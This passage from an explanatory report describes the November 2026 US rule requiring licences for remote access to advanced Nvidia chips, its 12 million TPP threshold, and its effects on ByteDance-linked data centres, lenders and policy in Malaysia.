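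The Norwegian deal resembles the Malaysian one in that Aivres was one of the suppliers and the cloud operator depended heavily on ByteDance. The Australian bank Macquarie lent US$105 million towards the chips and required Nscale to monitor how Spring used them and report anything suspicious. Lenders can evidently demand closer supervision than cloud operators say they normally provide. Nobody has reported whether Aolani's lenders asked for the same.

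ByteDance was still adding rented chips late in 2026. The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China's ByteDance* (2026) reports that in November banks paused a loan for Nvidia chips that the company would have used remotely.

ByteDance has not published a budget for overseas computing. The closest figure comes from the South China Morning Post, which reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend about US$14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026, up from roughly US$12 billion in 2025. But the plan depended on Nvidia being allowed to sell the chips into China, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026), so the figure is a poor guide to spending in Malaysia. In February 2026 Nvidia had still not accepted the US conditions for letting ByteDance buy the H200, an older and weaker chip than the B200.

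## US limits on remote use of chips, and their effects

By renting Nvidia chips outside China, ByteDance could train models on hardware that it needed a US licence to buy. US officials fear that models trained this way could help China develop weapons, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation. They also worry about diversion, in which controlled chips reach unauthorised places or users. In November 2026, the US tried to address both problems with one rule, and both parts of it affect Malaysia.

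### How the US reached the November rule

For years BIS treated remote computing as outside its controls. It said so in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Export rules cover goods, software and technology, and a customer who sends data and gets results back receives none of these.

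The Biden administration issued a much broader rule in January 2025, in its last days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Malaysia was in a middle group of countries, each limited to the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

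As a side effect, that announcement let sellers argue that the US had also stopped requiring licences for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* dates the opening to that month. BIS took a year to reject the argument. It reasoned that the requirement for Chinese companies was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and so did not end with it, according to the legal note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026).

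In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would give BIS explicit power to require licences for remote access to chips, but it still needed the Senate's approval. In August, BIS was reportedly reviewing the issue itself.

In the end the administration used an existing law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS announced an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The agency said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the text. Stan reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write.

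BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November, when it was published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Some press accounts mistakenly give 16 November as the effective date.

### What now needs a licence

Under the remote-access requirement, sellers of advanced chips anywhere in the world need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing. The requirement also covers access by companies from Macau and the other countries under US arms embargoes, such as Iran and North Korea. It depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so it applies equally to ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary and its Beijing office.

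The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers data centres "wherever located" that serve companies from the embargoed countries. It therefore covers a cluster in Norway that serves ByteDance, even though Norway is a US ally. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) misstates this scope, saying that the restrictions apply to data centres in the embargoed countries.

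The rule bases the licence requirement on the chips and what a data centre will do with them, and does not treat renting as an export. This lets BIS keep most of its earlier position on remote computing. If a data centre buys chips for permitted customers and later starts renting more than the limit to Chinese customers, the change of use requires a licence, even though no chip has moved.

The second part of the rule requires sellers to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion in those countries higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed.

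The exemption for American companies lets Microsoft and Google keep equipping their Malaysian data centres without a licence, but Aolani, which is based in Singapore, needs one. The exemption doesn't cover remote access, so a US cloud operator would need a licence to supply ByteDance with more than 12 million TPP from Malaysia.

In principle, a licence is possible in both cases. BIS will review applications under the remote-access requirement case by case and has not stated a presumption of denial.

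### How many chips make 12 million TPP

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) first defined TPP as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is the number of trillions of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second. Chip makers already count each multiply-and-add as two operations, so in practice TPP is their published speed multiplied by the bit length.

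Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying that by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre passes the 12 million limit with its 758th H100. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but TPP uses the "dense" figure.

A B200 performs 4,500 to 5,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, depending on its server. This equals 36,000 to 40,000 TPP per chip, so between 300 and 333 chips reach the limit. The 40,000 figure applies to the GB200 NVL72, the 72-chip cabinet in ByteDance's reported deal with Aolani. Four cabinets total 11.5 million TPP, and five exceed the limit.

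| Chips | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One NVL72 cabinet | 2.9 million | 0.24 |
| 2,048 H800s, which DeepSeek used to train V3 | 32 million | 2.7 |
| 2,304 B200s, which Nscale rents to ByteDance in Norway | 83–92 million | 7–8 |
| 36,000 B200s, ByteDance's reported Malaysian cluster | 1.3–1.4 billion | 108–120 |

The limit is low for an industry that builds data centers of tens of megawatts, since four NVL72 cabinets draw only about half a megawatt. TPP also measures speed, so it doesn't indicate how large a model someone trains, because a customer with fewer chips can do the same work over a longer period. Each new generation of chips will reach the limit with fewer units unless BIS raises it.

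Data centres in separate buildings count as one if they share work and data over a network. Morrison Foerster expects companies to use the comment period, which ends on 19 January 2027, to question how BIS will calculate the total.

### TikTok and existing contracts

BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems from the remote-access requirement because it considers them less of a threat to national security. ByteDance can therefore keep renting chips to recommend TikTok videos. Storing and sending those videos takes few AI chips in any case.

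The exemption doesn't cover AI research, chatbots or video generators, which are the reported purposes of the Aolani cluster. It also doesn't appear in the part of the rule on shipments to Malaysia, so a Singapore-based operator that wanted new chips in Johor for TikTok's recommendations would apparently still need a licence for them.

Data centres that were already providing Chinese companies with more than the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that do not get one "face future export restrictions". Under that wording, operators do not have to switch off their servers, but the threat is serious for a company still buying chips. For example, any chips that Aolani adds in Malaysia in early 2027 will need a licence regardless of who uses them.

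The legality of older deals is less settled than BIS's advisory opinions suggest. Morrison Foerster warns that the rule makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of past deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. If BIS tried to punish an operator for renting out computing before November 2026, the operator could cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

### Megaspeed, a different kind of case

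Much of the debate about diversion concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud operator and Nvidia customer. US officials are investigating whether anyone used it to get around export controls. Johnson cites reports of US$12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and of suspicions that some of the chips went to China. Megaspeed denies the allegations.

The company has a large presence in Johor. A photograph in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) shows a big data centre it was building in Kota Tinggi district in October 2026. Bridge, the landlord of ByteDance's site at Sedenak, once supplied the company, according to *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026).

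If the allegations about Megaspeed are true, someone broke rules that existed long before November 2026. The same rules allowed ByteDance's reported rental arrangement with Aolani, which nobody has publicly accused of moving chips to China.

### Loans, shipments and shares

Banks reacted before BIS had publicly decided any licence application. Dina, citing Bloomberg, wrote on 18 November that Citigroup and JPMorgan had added terms on US chip exports to a loan for Bridge. Lenders have since started asking borrowers to prove they hold US licences before they can draw money to buy chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026).

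On 25 November Bloomberg reported that four loans worth a combined US$7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, as Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, recounts. The borrowers serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Nobody had reported a cancelled deal by then. The Chinese financial site 中财网 gives the individual amounts in 中财网's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026):

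- Bridge wanted US$6.6 billion, and banks postponed their checks on the loan.
- Aolani wanted US$480 million and faced further questions from banks. This is the loan for chips that ByteDance would have used remotely.
- Digital Halo, a company backed by the Swiss investment firm Partners Group, wanted US$372 million, and one bank pulled out.
- A data centre in Thailand wanted US$300 million, and a private credit fund withdrew.

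The four loans total US$7.75 billion, and Bridge accounts for 85% of that. If Bridge's US$6.6 billion includes the US$2.8 billion it borrowed in 2025, the new money at stake is closer to US$5 billion.

The rule has caused difficulty even for Bridge, which as a landlord does not need to own AI chips. Its loans depend on tenants that may now be unable to get them.

Loans to data-centre companies in Asia-Pacific have exceeded US$49 billion since 2023, according to El Financiero's *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (2026), so the four delayed loans equal about 16% of that total. Banks that have already lent are also trying to reduce their exposure. The Singapore bank DBS was arranging for investors to take on the risk of about US$1 billion of loans, and 中财网 reports that the news slowed the deal. DayOne, which the same article calls ByteDance's largest data-centre supplier, suspended its plan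 to list in the US.

In early December, AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) reported that banks were still delaying plans to share loans among several lenders because some borrowers might not get licences. Most of this reporting relies on unnamed sources, but the accounts agree, and one would expect a bank to be cautious when its borrower may be unable to buy the equipment whose income would repay the loan.

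Nvidia also reportedly paused shipments, which a seller would have to do anyway for any order that now needs a licence but doesn't have one. Some goods already in transit are exempt for 30 days.

Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian contractor that builds power connections, fell by as much as 19.35% to RM2.71 on 17 November after the US chip rule, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). That was the day's low, so it may overstate the lasting loss. The fall suggests that investors expected fewer new data centres, since MN Holdings has no chips of its own to license.

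### Malaysia's response

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship US-made high-performance AI chips, or to send them through the country. The rule is meant to prevent diversion and does not affect a company that keeps its chips in Johor and rents them to ByteDance.

The trade minister, Johari Ghani, told data-centre operators to comply with the November rule. He said it would give investors "clear direction", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also planned to ask US officials how licensing works and what the rule means for services to third parties. He promised to inform all 117 approved projects once he had the requirements, but did not yet know how the rule would affect companies' financing.

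He was more guarded about diversion, saying that Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants of its data centres had re-exported chips illegally and that it would need to see shipping documents before acting against anyone. Malaysia is nevertheless investigating Megaspeed's local unit. The government also planned to warn data centres about companies on US blacklists and was considering new legislation. A warning is useful because the Entity List restricts supplies to the companies it names, whether or not they use 12 million TPP.

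Malaysia cannot easily refuse. BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and listed import restrictions and a lower standing in the US export system among the possible penalties. American companies also own some of the largest projects in the country, and they benefit from the exemption.

### Arguments over the rule

Supporters see it as closing an obvious loophole. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it would help protect America's lead in AI. This reasoning holds if the danger comes from what a Chinese company can do with a powerful model, because it then makes little difference whether the company bought the chips or rented them.

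US policy has not been entirely consistent, however. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of some chip sales to China itself, including Nvidia's H200. The H200 has less than half the TPP of a B200, so allowing its sale while restricting use of the B200 is defensible. Concern about 758 rented H200s in Malaysia is harder to justify if BIS will consider approving sales of the same chip to buyers in China.

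The most immediate objection to the limits is that they would hurt Southeast Asia's economy. Garekar writes that the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom. People in the industry quoted by 中财网 expect slower growth rather than a halt, which seems more likely because American companies can still build there without a licence. Local and Singaporean operators, even those with no Chinese customers, must wait for a licence to buy chips that American competitors can install immediately.

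The limits are also hard to enforce, because sellers and data centres have to find out who ultimately owns each customer, and BIS has to decide many more applications. The exemption for recommendation systems is hard to police unless cloud operators start monitoring their customers' work. Lenders may help with enforcement, since banks that demand proof of a licence give operators a strong reason to apply.

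Critics also argue that the rule will push Chinese companies towards Chinese chips, but that switch is more complicated in Malaysia than in China. In May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a project to install servers with Huawei's Ascend AI chips, with 3,000 units due by 2026. Teo's office withdrew the remarks a day later, and the trade ministry said the project was private and that the government had not endorsed it. BIS had warned that month that using Ascend chips could break US export rules, because Huawei probably relied on American technology to make them. A Johor operator that replaced Nvidia's chips with Huawei's could therefore lose access to American suppliers.

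The objection is stronger inside China, where ByteDance can use domestic chips without needing anything from BIS. But Beijing was already pressing companies to buy those chips in 2025, and ByteDance still planned to spend more on Nvidia chips in 2026. It evidently did not think Chinese chips were good enough, or plentiful enough, to do without Nvidia. The rule will probably leave ByteDance short of computing for a while and later lead it to buy more Chinese chips.
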